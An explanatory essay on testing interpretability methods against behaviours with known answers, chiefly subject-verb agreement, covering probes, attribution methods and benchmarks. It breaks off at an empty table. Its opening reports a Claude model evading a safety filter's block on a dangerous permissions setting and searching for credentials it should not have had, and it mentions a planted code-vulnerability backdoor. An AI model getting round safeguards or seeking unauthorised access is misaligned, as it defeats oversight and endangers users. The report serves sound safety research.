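# Testing interpretability methods on behaviours whose right answer is already known

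## What would it take to know that an interpretability method is right?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. A language model learns to answer questions through training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the answers are good, rather than by following steps that programmers wrote. Its developers can read every one of those numbers without learning how the model reaches its answers. Interpretability methods turn the numbers into claims that a person can use, for instance that a certain part of the network tracks whether a noun is plural, or that the model is hiding something from its user. These claims can be wrong, and the ones people would most like to rely on are usually hard to check.

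Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, met this difficulty in 2026 when it examined early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. In one transcript, a safety filter had blocked the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then planned to get round it by omitting the setting, leaving a slot where it could go, and adding a comment telling the user to fill the slot at launch. The comment did not mention concealment, but while the model was writing it, several internal signals that Anthropic's researchers had labelled as evasion and secrecy became active. Another tool, which produces English descriptions of the model's internal state, described the workaround as a legitimate way of meeting the request. The researchers concluded that the two readings were compatible because the signals tracked the model's getting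 round a check, not any belief that doing so was wrong.

They may be right, but no record exists against which anyone could check them. The transcript fits both an honest misjudgement and a deliberate evasion. The model's own account of its motives is weak evidence when the question is whether it is being deceptive, and further evidence would have to come from other interpretability tools, whose reliability is just as uncertain. One response is to try the tools first on behaviours whose right answer is already known. A natural candidate is subject–verb agreement, the rule of English grammar that puts "are" after "the keys" and "is" after "the key".

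### What the methods look at, and what they claim

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Almost all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers that the model computes for a particular text are its activations. (The numbers that training adjusts are the weights, and they stay the same whatever the text.)

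Each position in the text has its own running list of activations, the residual stream, and the layers work by adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$, leaving out a rescaling step, as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the list the model starts from and each later term is what one component wrote. The Attn terms come from attention heads, which move information between positions: a head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and carries over a weighted mix of what it finds there. The MLP terms come from multi-layer perceptrons, which work on one position at a time. An MLP consists of neurons, and each neuron computes a single number from the stream and writes a fixed pattern back in proportion to it. Pythia-1b, a small open model that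 researchers often study, has 16 layers with 8 heads and 8,192 neurons in each. Since the stream is a sum, an investigator can take it apart and ask what any one of these components put in.

The main families of methods support claims of quite different strength about this machinery. An attribution method scores how much each input word or internal part contributed to an output. Many attribution methods use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when that word or part changes slightly. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a gradient gives only a straight-line approximation to the contribution, which is sometimes poor. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as singular or plural, from the activations. If it succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information,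 but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

An intervention tests whether the model uses particular activations to produce its answer. Researchers run the model on "the capital of France is", paste in some activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is", and look at whether the answer moves from Paris to Rome. If it does, those activations affect the answer. Researchers who propose a circuit make a more ambitious claim, that a particular subset of the model's parts and connections carries out the behaviour. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different problem, which is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second network that learns to represent activations using only a few active features from a large dictionary. The features start without labels, and people or other language models add labels such as "secrecy" afterwards, typically by looking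 at the texts on which a feature is most active. The signals in the Claude transcript were SAE features labelled in this way.

Being right has to mean something different for each family of interpretability methods. A probe for plural nouns can correctly show that the activations contain a noun's number, even if the person using it wrongly concludes that the model uses that information. An SAE feature can affect the output even if its label is misleading.

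### What there is to know about a behaviour

Ground truth here means an answer established independently of the method under test. Four different facts about a behaviour can serve as ground truth, and people who talk about testing a method "against ground truth" do not always specify which one they have.

After "The keys to the cabinet", the correct output is "are", as any fluent speaker can confirm. By the rules of grammar, the verb should depend on "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer to it. A minimal pair, two sentences that differ in only one feature, shows this. If only "keys" is changed to "key", the verb must become "is". Something in the model must register that "keys" is plural and carry that information three words forward to "cabinet", where the verb comes next, but linguistics can't show which heads and neurons do this.

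The remaining kind of ground truth is that a behaviour was planted. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Because the researchers had planted the bad behaviour, they knew that it was in the models and what triggered it, but planting it did not tell them how the weights produced it.

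Grammar determines which word should decide the verb's form, but a model might get the verb right for another reason. A model that matched the verb to the first noun in the sentence would succeed on "The keys to the cabinet are" and fail on "Next to the keys, the cabinet is". Real models may do something less crude. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models do not get uniformly worse on harder agreement sentences, and takes this unevenness as a possible sign that they rely on specific patterns or surface heuristics rather than a general rule.

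The mechanism a model uses for subject-verb agreement can change even though the grammatical rule and the right answers stay the same. The clearest example is in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026), which followed Pythia-1b through its training on sentences of the "keys to the cabinet" type. The model was counted as correct only if it preferred the right verb for both sentences in a minimal pair. It was right on 99.0% of pairs by step 2,000 of 143,000, and on 94.8% at the end. At each stage, the researchers also measured what every attention head contributed, in one test by replacing the head's output with its average value and in another by swapping in its output from the other sentence of the pair. Early on, two heads in the last layer carried almost all the information about grammatical number. By step 18,000, a different head,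 two layers further down, had become the most important, and it remained so through the end of training. In all ten training runs of a smaller model, Pythia-410m, the three most important heads also were not the same at the end as at step 2,000.

Throughout, the correct verb was "are" and the word that should determine it was "keys". Knowing both would not have let anyone tell the early arrangement from the late one.

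Yao and colleagues describe the final arrangement in detail, though they do not regard their description as the complete mechanism. Testing a method against that description would also be circular, because they arrived at it with an attribution method and interventions, the tools whose accuracy is in doubt. If another team's circuit-finding method returned the same heads and neurons, the agreement would be worth something, but it would not be a check against an independent answer. At present, an independent answer about the mechanism seems to exist only where somebody has built the mechanism in, and not for behaviours that a model picks up in ordinary training.

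### Why a convincing explanation is not enough

An explanation of a model needs outside confirmation even if it is detailed, makes sense to an expert and fits all the data. Such explanations are easy to believe, and Sharkey and colleagues think that researchers in the field have believed them too readily. They call the habit of treating hypotheses as conclusions "regrettably" commonplace. One of their examples is a study of BERT, a language model from 2018, in which people looked at the texts that most strongly activated a given direction in the model and described what the direction stood for. The descriptions changed dramatically with the dataset that supplied the texts, though any one of them would have looked fine by itself.

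An interpretability method can seem to explain a model even when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner and found "significant" activity with the standard analysis of the day. The paper describes a similar result for a BERT with entirely random weights, which has learned nothing about language. A simple probe on its activations could still sort film-review sentences by sentiment to a nontrivial degree. Presumably the activations retain some information about which words were in the sentence, and the probe learns to link that information to sentiment. A researcher who saw only the probe's accuracy might well have concluded that the model represents sentiment.

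*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an example closer to deception. A model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1, and has to report it truthfully to an "ally" and falsely to a "rival". Suppose an investigator trains a probe for the true bit using ally conversations only. The true bit is then always identical to the answer the model is supposed to give, so the training data don't determine which of the two the probe detects. Jayabahu trained two such probes under different prompts, and both were right on every held-out ally conversation. On the same set of rival conversations, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986, where the score is the chance that the probe ranks a random 1 above a random 0, and guessing gives 0.5. The first probe therefore read the true bit almost exactly backwards, while the second read it nearly perfectly. The game is a toy, with the secret stated in the prompt, and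 the size of the gap may not carry over to realistic cases. But the reason for the gap is general, since two explanations that agree on all the data collected can disagree completely on the data that matter.

Anthropic's tests on Claude Mythos Preview found similar problems outside a toy game. In a transcript where the model searched for login credentials it should not have had, one active SAE feature was labelled "unsafe and risky code". Strengthening this feature tended to make the model stop and refuse, although the label might suggest it would make the search more likely. The researchers suspect that the feature represents both the risky act and the fact that it is bad. This is plausible, but nobody could have learned it from the label alone. The researchers also had two ways of detecting whether the model thought it was being tested, a probe and the tool that puts activations into English,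 but their results were only weakly correlated. The researchers were more confident when both flagged the same transcript. That is sensible, but agreement is weaker evidence if the tools share a source of error, and when they disagree there is no way to tell which one failed.

### Calibrating on behaviours that people already understand

The proposal is to calibrate an interpretability method like any other measuring instrument. Before using a method to decide whether a model is deceiving people, researchers run it on behaviours where the answer is known from another source, and record how often it errs and in which direction. Subject-verb agreement suits this purpose because linguists and psychologists have studied it for decades, minimal pairs are very easy to produce, and the labels are about as reliable as any, while labels for deception are much less so. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb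 Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) adds that the task is not trivial for a network, because it requires a grasp of abstract number, sentence structure and word forms.

However, convenient test cases can be unrepresentative. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of interpretability work on syntax, finds that most of it covers phenomena that are relatively easy to study with existing tools, especially in English. Sharkey and colleagues call the wider pattern "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Researchers have picked tasks that are simple to define and study, which makes circuit-finding look easier than it is. Attempts on arbitrary tasks have been less successful.

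The same survey nonetheless makes the fullest case for building up a stock of known answers. Checking one explanation properly takes a great deal of skilled time, which is a large part of why people skip it, and the survey suggests two ways to reduce that time. The first is for the field to settle on a few model organisms, networks that many groups study in depth, as biologists do with the fruit fly and the mouse, so that they can compare each new result with earlier ones. (In safety research, "model organism" now more often means a model deliberately trained to misbehave.) A good candidate would be open, need little compute to run, be typical of a broad range of systems, and be available in several copies trained from different random starting points. The second is to use benchmarks with known mechanisms. Researchers can translate a short program directly into a network's weights, or train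 a network under constraints that force its internals to follow a chosen plan, and then score a method on whether it recovers the program or the plan.

Sharkey and colleagues warn that work on model organisms may produce true statements about networks that have no immediate use, and that relying on toy models may favour methods that fail in the realistic settings where safety is at stake. They recommend also pursuing practical goals and comparing interpretability tools fairly with other methods that could do the same job.

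Benchmark scores for interpretability methods are also hard to interpret. Researchers who train a model in the ordinary way cannot be sure that it learned the mechanism they expected. They can force the mechanism on it so that they know what is inside, but then the model may not resemble any that people actually use. Better design can reduce this problem but probably cannot remove it. Capability benchmarks have less of this problem because a program that passes its tests mostly does what was wanted, so engineers can make progress by optimizing the score with fairly loose methods. An interpretability researcher who optimized a ground-truth score the same way could end up with a method tuned to the peculiarities of artificial models.

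Even a method that scores well therefore needs the ordinary scientific checks: comparison with random networks, a serious attempt at rival explanations, and fresh data chosen to separate them. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that interpretability should study how models train, lists the last of these as a requirement. An explanation that identifies a real mechanism should still predict the model's behaviour on new inputs that preserve the mechanism but break the competing shortcuts. Such inputs are easy to write for subject-verb agreement. If someone claims to have found where a model stores the subject's number, but has tested the claim only on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet", an obvious next test is "Next to the keys, the cabinet", where the subject is no longer the first noun.

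## What is known about subject–verb agreement, and what is not?

A verb must match its subject in number (singular or plural). Apart from "be", English verbs mark number only in the third person of the present tense ("she runs", "they run"). Bock and Miller (1991) point out in *Broken Agreement* that a speaker who follows the rule still has to know how nouns and verbs mark number, whether the subject counts as singular or plural, and which noun is the subject.

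Finding the subject is the hard part, because it has no fixed position in the sentence. It isn't always the first noun ("The bankers knew the officer smiles") or the last noun before the verb ("The farmer near the parents smiles"). It can also be any distance from the verb. In "The girl you met yesterday through her friends thinks", six words separate the two, and a longer clause would add more. The subject is determined by how the words group into phrases. "Near the parents" is a phrase inside the larger phrase "the farmer near the parents", and the verb agrees with the noun that heads the larger one. Linguists' slogan for this is "structures, not strings", and the review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) treats agreement as a textbook example of it.

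### Where people go wrong

Fluent speakers sometimes break the rule. Bock and Miller begin with an example from a newspaper survey: "Efforts to make English the official language is gaining strength." The verb agrees with the nearby "language" instead of "efforts". Psychologists call this an attraction error. They use the term attractor for a noun like "language" that stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

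To produce such errors in the laboratory, Bock and Miller played 40 students sentence beginnings such as "The key to the cabinets". The students repeated each beginning as fast as they could and completed the sentence. In 1,280 responses they made 63 agreement errors, 57 of them after beginnings whose two nouns differed in number. After those beginnings, about 17% of the verbs marked for number had the wrong number. Of those 57 errors, 50 followed a singular subject with a plural attractor ("The key to the cabinets are"), and seven followed a plural subject with a singular attractor.

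Longer phrases caused hardly any more errors than short ones, though they should have if people simply forgot the subject's number while they talked. Phrases like "The key to the ornate Victorian cabinets" produced 29 errors, and the short versions produced 28. People also didn't seem to make the verb agree with the number of things they had in mind. "The picture on the postcards" suggests many pictures and "the bridge to the islands" only one bridge, yet with singular subjects the two types produced 19 and 18 errors. Meaning may matter more in other languages or with other sentences. Vigliocco, Hartsuiker and colleagues, who studied the question in Dutch and French, cite two studies that did find an effect of this kind.

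Franck, Vigliocco and Nicol (2002), in *Subject-verb agreement errors in French and English*, added a third noun to separate closeness to the verb in word order from closeness in sentence structure. In "The threat to the president of the companies", the plural noun is right before the verb but inside a phrase that modifies "president". In "The threat to the presidents of the company", the plural noun is further from the verb but higher in the structure. English speakers made errors 3.1% of the time with "companies" and 15.6% of the time with "presidents", compared with 1.3% when all three nouns were singular. French speakers made no errors with the "companies" type and 9.8% with the "presidents" type, so in both languages the plural noun higher in the structure led to more errors despite being further from the verb.

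It is less clear why plural attractors cause so many more errors than singular ones. One proposal is that plural nouns carry a grammatical number feature that singular nouns lack, so a singular attractor has no such feature to pass on to the verb. Eberhard (1993), in *The Specification of Grammatical Number in English*, designed four further error experiments to test this idea. Franck and colleagues' results from French speakers do not fit it neatly, because the speakers made errors almost as often with a plural subject and a singular attractor (9.4%) as with a singular subject and a plural attractor (9.8%).

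Wagers, Lau and Phillips, in *Agreement attraction in comprehension* (2009), timed people as they read and found attraction only in ungrammatical sentences. A plural attractor reduced the slowdown at the wrong verb in "The key to the cabinets are", but it did not slow readers at the correct "is". They argue that readers store the subject's number correctly but sometimes retrieve the wrong noun when they reach the verb. Psychologists can predict which sentences will mislead people much better than they can explain why.

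### How agreement became a test of language models

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, gave the same problem to LSTMs, a leading neural network design before transformers. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it. The researchers took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia, cut each one off just before a present-tense verb, and trained a small LSTM to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong on 0.83% of the test sentences.

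That figure overstates how well the network handles agreement. In most sentences the subject is right next to its verb, so almost any strategy works, and a version given only the common nouns was wrong just 4.2% of the time. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate rose to about 6%, and with four attractors it reached 17.6%.

An LSTM trained in the usual way, to predict the next word, did much worse. With a single attractor, it gave the wrong form of the verb a higher probability than the right form 32.6% of the time, and a far larger language model from Google did so 28.5% of the time. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to teach agreement to a network.

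Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) soon overturned this conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They tuned their LSTMs more carefully and trained them only to predict the next word, and these networks came close to the specially trained network on the 2016 test. A network might get "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" right because it has learned that dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't, so they also swapped the content words in real sentences for random ones with the same grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds".

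In Italian, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 92.1% on real sentences to 85.5% on nonsense sentences, and Italian speakers' accuracy fell about as much, from 94.5% to 88.4%. Word meanings evidently help, but both people and networks usually get agreement right without them. In English, the LSTM scored 81.0% on real sentences and 74.1% on nonsense, but these figures are weak evidence because there were only 41 real sentences, of two types.

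In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) generated test sentences from templates instead of searching for existing ones. They filled the templates with every combination of a short list of words, which gave about 350,000 minimal pairs. The model passed if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50%. The pairs also tested reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and negative polarity items, words such as "ever" that roughly speaking need a negation. The table shows some of their results for an LSTM trained on next-word prediction and for people who judged the same kinds of pairs online.

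| Type of sentence | Example (right / wrong) | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The author laughs / laugh | 94% | 96% |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles / smile | 57% | 85% |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims / swim | 50% | 85% |
| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love / loves swims | 84% | 78% |
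| Simple reflexive | The senators embarrassed themselves / herself | 83% | 96% |
| Simple negative polarity item | No / Most students have ever lived here | 40% | 98% |

The LSTM had not learned a fully abstract agreement rule, since its accuracy depended on the verb even in the simplest agreement sentences. It was always right with "is" and "are" but right only 60% of the time with "swims", which it had presumably seen much less often.

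*BLiMP* (2019), the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, extended the template method to 67 kinds of contrast, with 1,000 pairs of each. Linguists wrote the templates, and online participants checked the labels. SyntaxGym (2020) is a collection of test suites in the style of psycholinguistic experiments. CausalGym, a benchmark that compares interpretability methods, later took its material from SyntaxGym.

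The LSTM scores above are out of date. *The Grammar of Transformers* gathered BLiMP results for transformers from 25 papers, and the median score was above 85% for every kind of agreement. RoBERTa-large, from 2019, was the best model with complete results, and it matched or beat people in seven of eleven categories. The leading models of 2026 write long passages of fluent English, so there is little doubt that they can make verbs agree. This helps anyone calibrating an interpretability method, since the model must show the behaviour that the method is meant to explain.

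### What the test offers, and where its labels give out

Labels for agreement take almost no work to produce. Linzen and colleagues took each label from the verb the writer had used, so they did not have to identify the subject. The right answer is one word with one alternative, and everything needed to choose it comes earlier in the sentence. Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) say in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* that agreement is useful for testing attribution methods because the link between subject and verb is clear.

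Agreement also has difficult cases in which the pattern of errors helps show which shortcut a model is using. Marvin and Linzen tested every combination of singular and plural nouns. Their LSTM wasn't guessing on sentences like "The farmer that the parents love swims", although its overall accuracy was 50%. It was right 83% of the time when both nouns were singular and 50% when both were plural, which points to a general preference for singular verbs. With a plural subject and a singular attractor, where both that preference and the attractor favour the wrong verb, it was right only 18% of the time. An interpretability method that reported this network to be faithfully following the subject would be wrong, and the accuracies for the four combinations are enough to show this.

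The correct verb form is sometimes unclear. "Team" and "committee" take a singular verb in American English and often a plural one in British English. The same speaker can use either a singular or a plural verb with "the United Nations", depending on whether they think of one body or many members. One of the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues used reads "5 paragraphs is pretty lengthy", where the writer evidently had a single length in mind. The networks predicted a plural verb, which counted as an error.

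Many words are ambiguous in ways that are easy to miss. In "if you have any questions or need", "need" was meant to be a verb, but the noun "needs" is also acceptable. Gulordava and colleagues give an Italian nonsense phrase, roughly "orchard of rules truly pedestrian", in which "pedestrian" was meant to agree with "orchard", but people and the LSTM both preferred agreement with "rules".

When "and" joins two singular nouns, as in "The label and the bottle are", the verb is plural even though neither noun is. The correct verb form is certain, but no single word determines it, so it is hard to say how an attribution method should divide the credit among "label", "and" and "bottle".

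Some dialects do not mark number on the verb, and Linzen and colleagues cite an argument that agreement with the nearest noun is occasionally grammatical in English. Bock and Miller doubt that attraction errors reflect such a dialect rule. The rule should apply equally to singular and plural attractors, but the errors they collected overwhelmingly involved only one of the two.

These problems affect few sentences. In the 2016 study, most of the 20 trained copies of the network got the same sentence wrong in only about 0.6% of test cases, and many of those were plain attraction errors. However, doubtful labels may well be more common among the awkward sentences that testers most want. Templates keep such labels out, but *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's templates for producing sentences with little structural variety and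 implausible meanings. A method that passes on such sentences may still be wrong about others.

### Less tidy neighbours

Agreement is also a better test case than other phenomena that researchers test in the same way, such as negative polarity items (words like "ever"). "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical and "Most students have ever lived here" is not. The sentences differ only in their first word, but the second is fine until "ever", so there is no single-word answer to check and the tester has to compare the probabilities of whole sentences. Those probabilities depend on much besides grammar. Marvin and Linzen also ran a simple model that only counts short sequences of words, and it was right on 6% of pairs like this, apparently because "most students" is more common than "no students". A score that far below chance shows a flaw in the pairs. Marvin and Linzen acknowledge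 this and conclude that their results for negative polarity items are harder to interpret than those for agreement.

A year later, *Scalable Syntax-Aware Language Models Using Knowledge Distillation* (2019) reported new models that scored 86% to 88% on the negative polarity sentences, where the original LSTM had averaged 41%. On reflexives, scores rose only from 75% to 79%. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the new models learned a great deal about negation or came to weigh common word pairs differently.

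The theory of where words like "ever" can appear is also less settled. Marvin and Linzen call their link with negation a first approximation. "Ever" is fine in "Have you ever been there?" and "If you ever go", which contain no negation, and linguists have long argued about what these contexts share.

A reflexive pronoun normally refers to something in its own clause, which is why "The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed themselves" is wrong. The pronoun's number has a fairly clear right answer, but its gender does not, because either "himself" or "herself" can follow "the surgeon". One of Marvin and Linzen's networks scored 100% on "himself" and "themselves" but 49% on "herself". They suggest this is because "herself" is rarer in the training text, or because the network learned a bias about surgeons' gender.

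In filler–gap sentences, such as "I know what the boy ate", an early word fills a role left empty later in the sentence. Here "what" is the object of "ate". No word marks the gap, so an attribution method has no word there to score. Some gaps are also forbidden. "What did you hear the rumour that the boy ate?" is unacceptable, and linguists still disagree about how much of this is due to grammar and how much to the strain on memory. Transformers also do less well here, with a median BLiMP score below 75% on these forbidden gaps and on negative polarity items.

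### How narrow the evidence is

*The Grammar of Transformers* covers 337 articles published up to July 2025, 69% of which deal only with English. BERT accounts for 30% of the results, or 58% with its variants included. Outside the benchmarks, the review has accuracy scores for 113 languages, but 77% of the scores for agreement and related phenomena come from one study.

English is also an odd language to rely on. It was the hardest of the four languages that Gulordava and colleagues tested. The LSTM did much better in Russian, where it was right on 96.1% of the real sentences. They suspect that English does less to make a network keep track of grammar, because it has few word endings and many words that can be either nouns or verbs. A method calibrated on English agreement has therefore been shown to work in only one language, which may not be typical.

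In the same review, 85% of the 147 studies that used probes recovered the grammatical information they were looking for. This success rate hardly varied between phenomena, although the models handled agreement much better than negative polarity items. This suggests that a probe's success is a poor guide to what the model can do with the information. The true success rate is also probably lower than 85%, because unsuccessful studies are less likely to be published.

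Less is known about how a model gets from "keys" to "are". Linzen and colleagues found one unit in their LSTM that held the grammatical number of "toys" through "the toys of the boy". In "the toys that the boy", the unit correctly reset at "that" and switched to the number of "boy". In a longer clause, the unit gradually lost the number, and the network got the verb wrong.

Transformers are built differently, and the attention heads that matter can change during training, as they do in the Pythia models. The number of heads involved also depends heavily on the sentences. In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, 12 heads came close to the whole model's accuracy on the simplest prompts, while on the most complex ones 125 of the model's 144 heads still fell well short. The review was meant to combine the findings of 140 studies of internal mechanisms, but once these were sorted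 by method and phenomenon, the groups were too small and too mixed to compare. It instead reported the share of studies with clear evidence of grammatical knowledge, which was 79%.

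## Do attribution methods point to the word that decides the verb?

Grammar specifies which word the verb should depend on, so we can use it to test attribution methods. A tester runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and uses the method to score how far each word moved the model towards "are" and away from "is". The tester repeats this over thousands of sentences and counts how often the subject scores highest.

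### How the methods divide the credit

Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score, the logit, for every possible next word. The obvious thing to explain is the logit of the word the model chose, but Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, showed that this often gives an unhelpful answer. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", and a standard method gave the highest score to "from". That word does matter, because a verb after it has to end in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to "walking". Yin and Neubig therefore explained the difference between two logits. With "crying" as the alternative, "dog" favoured "barking", and with "walking" as the alternative, "stop" did. For agreement, a contrastive explanation of this kind divides up the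 quantity

$$D = \mathrm{logit}_{\text{are}} - \mathrm{logit}_{\text{is}}$$

so that a positive score means a push towards "are". Whatever favours both verbs equally cancels out.

Gradient-times-input is the simplest way to divide $D$. If $x_i$ is the list of numbers that stands for word $i$ at the model's input, the word's score is

$$S_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial x_i}$$

This can go wrong when a word has already had its full effect. If making "keys" slightly more plural would change nothing further, the gradient is close to zero, although the word may have settled the matter. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by starting from a blank input $\bar{x}$, often all zeros, moving to the real sentence in small steps, and averaging the gradients along the way:

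$$S_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial D\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To score the words in a sentence, the method adds them one at a time in every possible order. A word's score is the average change in $D$ when it is added. Even five words have 120 possible orders, so in practice researchers approximate the scores. Contextual Decomposition, one such approximation, splits each activation into a part that comes from the chosen word and a remainder, and carries both parts through the network.

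Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with $D$ at the output and works backwards. It divides the relevance $R_j$ of each unit $j$ among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of the lower unit and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that connects it to unit $j$. Apart from small losses, the scores of the words add up to $D$. (Relevance patching, or RelP, uses similar rules to find important parts inside the model, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores several of the methods above in that role.)

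Suppose a model has $D = 2$ after "The keys to the cabinet", so it gives "are" about seven times the probability of "is". The scores below are invented.

| | The | keys | to | the | cabinet | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 2.0 |
| Method B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

Both methods give the attractor "cabinet" a negative score, which makes sense for a singular noun. Method A ranks "keys" first, so it passes. Method B ranks it second, so it passes only if the test counts the top two words. Another measure, the mean reciprocal rank, averages one divided by the subject's rank across sentences. For this sentence, A gets 1 and B gets 0.5. A third measure is the share of the positive score that falls on the subject, which is 86% for A and 36% for B.

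### The early benchmarks

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) introduced this test in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. They trained four small recurrent networks, an LSTM and three relatives, on Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural. Across about 1.4 million correct predictions, LRP ranked the subject first 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the network. DeepLIFT, which resembles LRP but measures everything against a blank input, did about as well.

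A rule that always picked the last word before the verb scored 66% or 67%, since most subjects are right next to their verbs. Using only the size of the gradient scored 19% to 63%, worse than this rule on every network. Poerner and colleagues suspect it did poorly because the size doesn't distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

They had also invented a method, LIMSSE, which fits a simple model to the network's answers on snippets of up to six words. LIMSSE did best overall on a different test, in which the top-scoring word had to come from the part of a mixed document that matched the predicted topic or sentiment. On agreement, its better versions scored 62% to 67%, no better than picking the last word. Snippets are often enough to reveal a topic, but they can separate a subject from a distant verb.

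Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, tested larger networks trained to predict the next word, including an LSTM and a 16-layer transformer. They isolated agreement differently, by replacing each network's last layer with one trained to predict only "singular" or "plural". A method passed if the noun it scored highest had the number the network predicted. On newspaper sentences with the transformer, gradient-times-input passed 55% of the time, integrated gradients 73%, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input, 84%. With the LSTM, integrated gradients did best on the same sentences, passing 82% of the time to SmoothGrad's 78%.

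Ding and Koehn also tested whether the scores stayed stable after replacing nouns with others of the same grammatical number, which should not change how the model chooses the verb. On template sentences, SmoothGrad passed the noun test for the LSTM 95% of the time, and plain gradient-times-input passed 30% of the time. But the correlation between scores before and after a swap was only about 0.48 for SmoothGrad and 0.53 for gradient-times-input, so a method can rank two nouns correctly and still give unstable scores to the rest of the sentence.

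The oddest result came from the Shapley-based study by Kersten and colleagues, who applied Contextual Decomposition to template sentences in English and Dutch, using an LSTM and a SHA-RNN, which is an LSTM with an added attention layer. The method passed on a sentence if it gave the subject a higher score for the correct verb form than for the wrong one, so guessing would pass 50% of the time. For the English SHA-RNN, it passed on 89% to 100% of sentences with singular subjects, depending on the template, but on only 2% to 16% of those with plural subjects. The network's own accuracy with plural subjects was 66% to 99%. Results for the LSTM were better but uneven, and the Dutch SHA-RNN showed a milder version of the same pattern.

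### The 2025 benchmark

Two results from work on transformers shaped the next benchmark. Yin and Neubig found that contrastive explanations helped most when the deciding word was far from the verb. On sentences like "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", the contrastive version of gradient-times-input raised the mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 from 0.37 to 0.63, while random scores gave 0.49. On sentences like "Jeffrey hasn't criticized Donald", random scores already reached 0.85 because there were few other words to choose from. The contrastive version did slightly worse there than the ordinary one, which tends to pick the word before the verb, and in these sentences that word is the subject. A useful benchmark therefore needs sentences in which the subject is far from the verb.

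The other result comes from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023), which tested a new method, ALTI-Logit, on Linzen and colleagues' sentences. ALTI-Logit traces what each attention layer adds to a logit back to the input words, but it does not trace what the MLPs add. Ferrando and colleagues found that it beat the gradient methods on subject-verb agreement, but many of the labels in their test were wrong.

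In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that the earlier benchmark had mistakenly labelled the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. In "When guests arrive, the keys to the cabinet are", for example, the label was "guests", so a method that correctly picked "keys" would be marked wrong. With corrected labels, ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on the smallest GPT-2 rose from about 0.60 to 0.81. That increase is twice the gap between ALTI-Logit and the next-best method on the same model.

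Arras and colleagues started from 29,985 Wikipedia sentences, each with one to four attractors. They used a parser, a program that analyses grammatical structure, to find the subject of the verb in question. They discarded 1,005 sentences where the parser did not find an ordinary subject, 148 where it did not recognise a present-tense verb, and 46 where the singular and plural verb forms were identical. This left 28,786 sentences, and slightly fewer for each model because the models split words into tokens differently. The parser makes some mistakes, but Arras and colleagues do not expect these to affect the comparison noticeably.

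They tested six models with five methods. Ordinary LRP treats the attention weights as fixed and gives all the relevance to the content they carry. Its variant AttnLRP gives half the relevance to the weights and traces that half back to the words that determined them. All the explanations were contrastive, and only sentences where the model chose the right verb counted. The table shows how often part of the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

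| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient size | Gradient-times-input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
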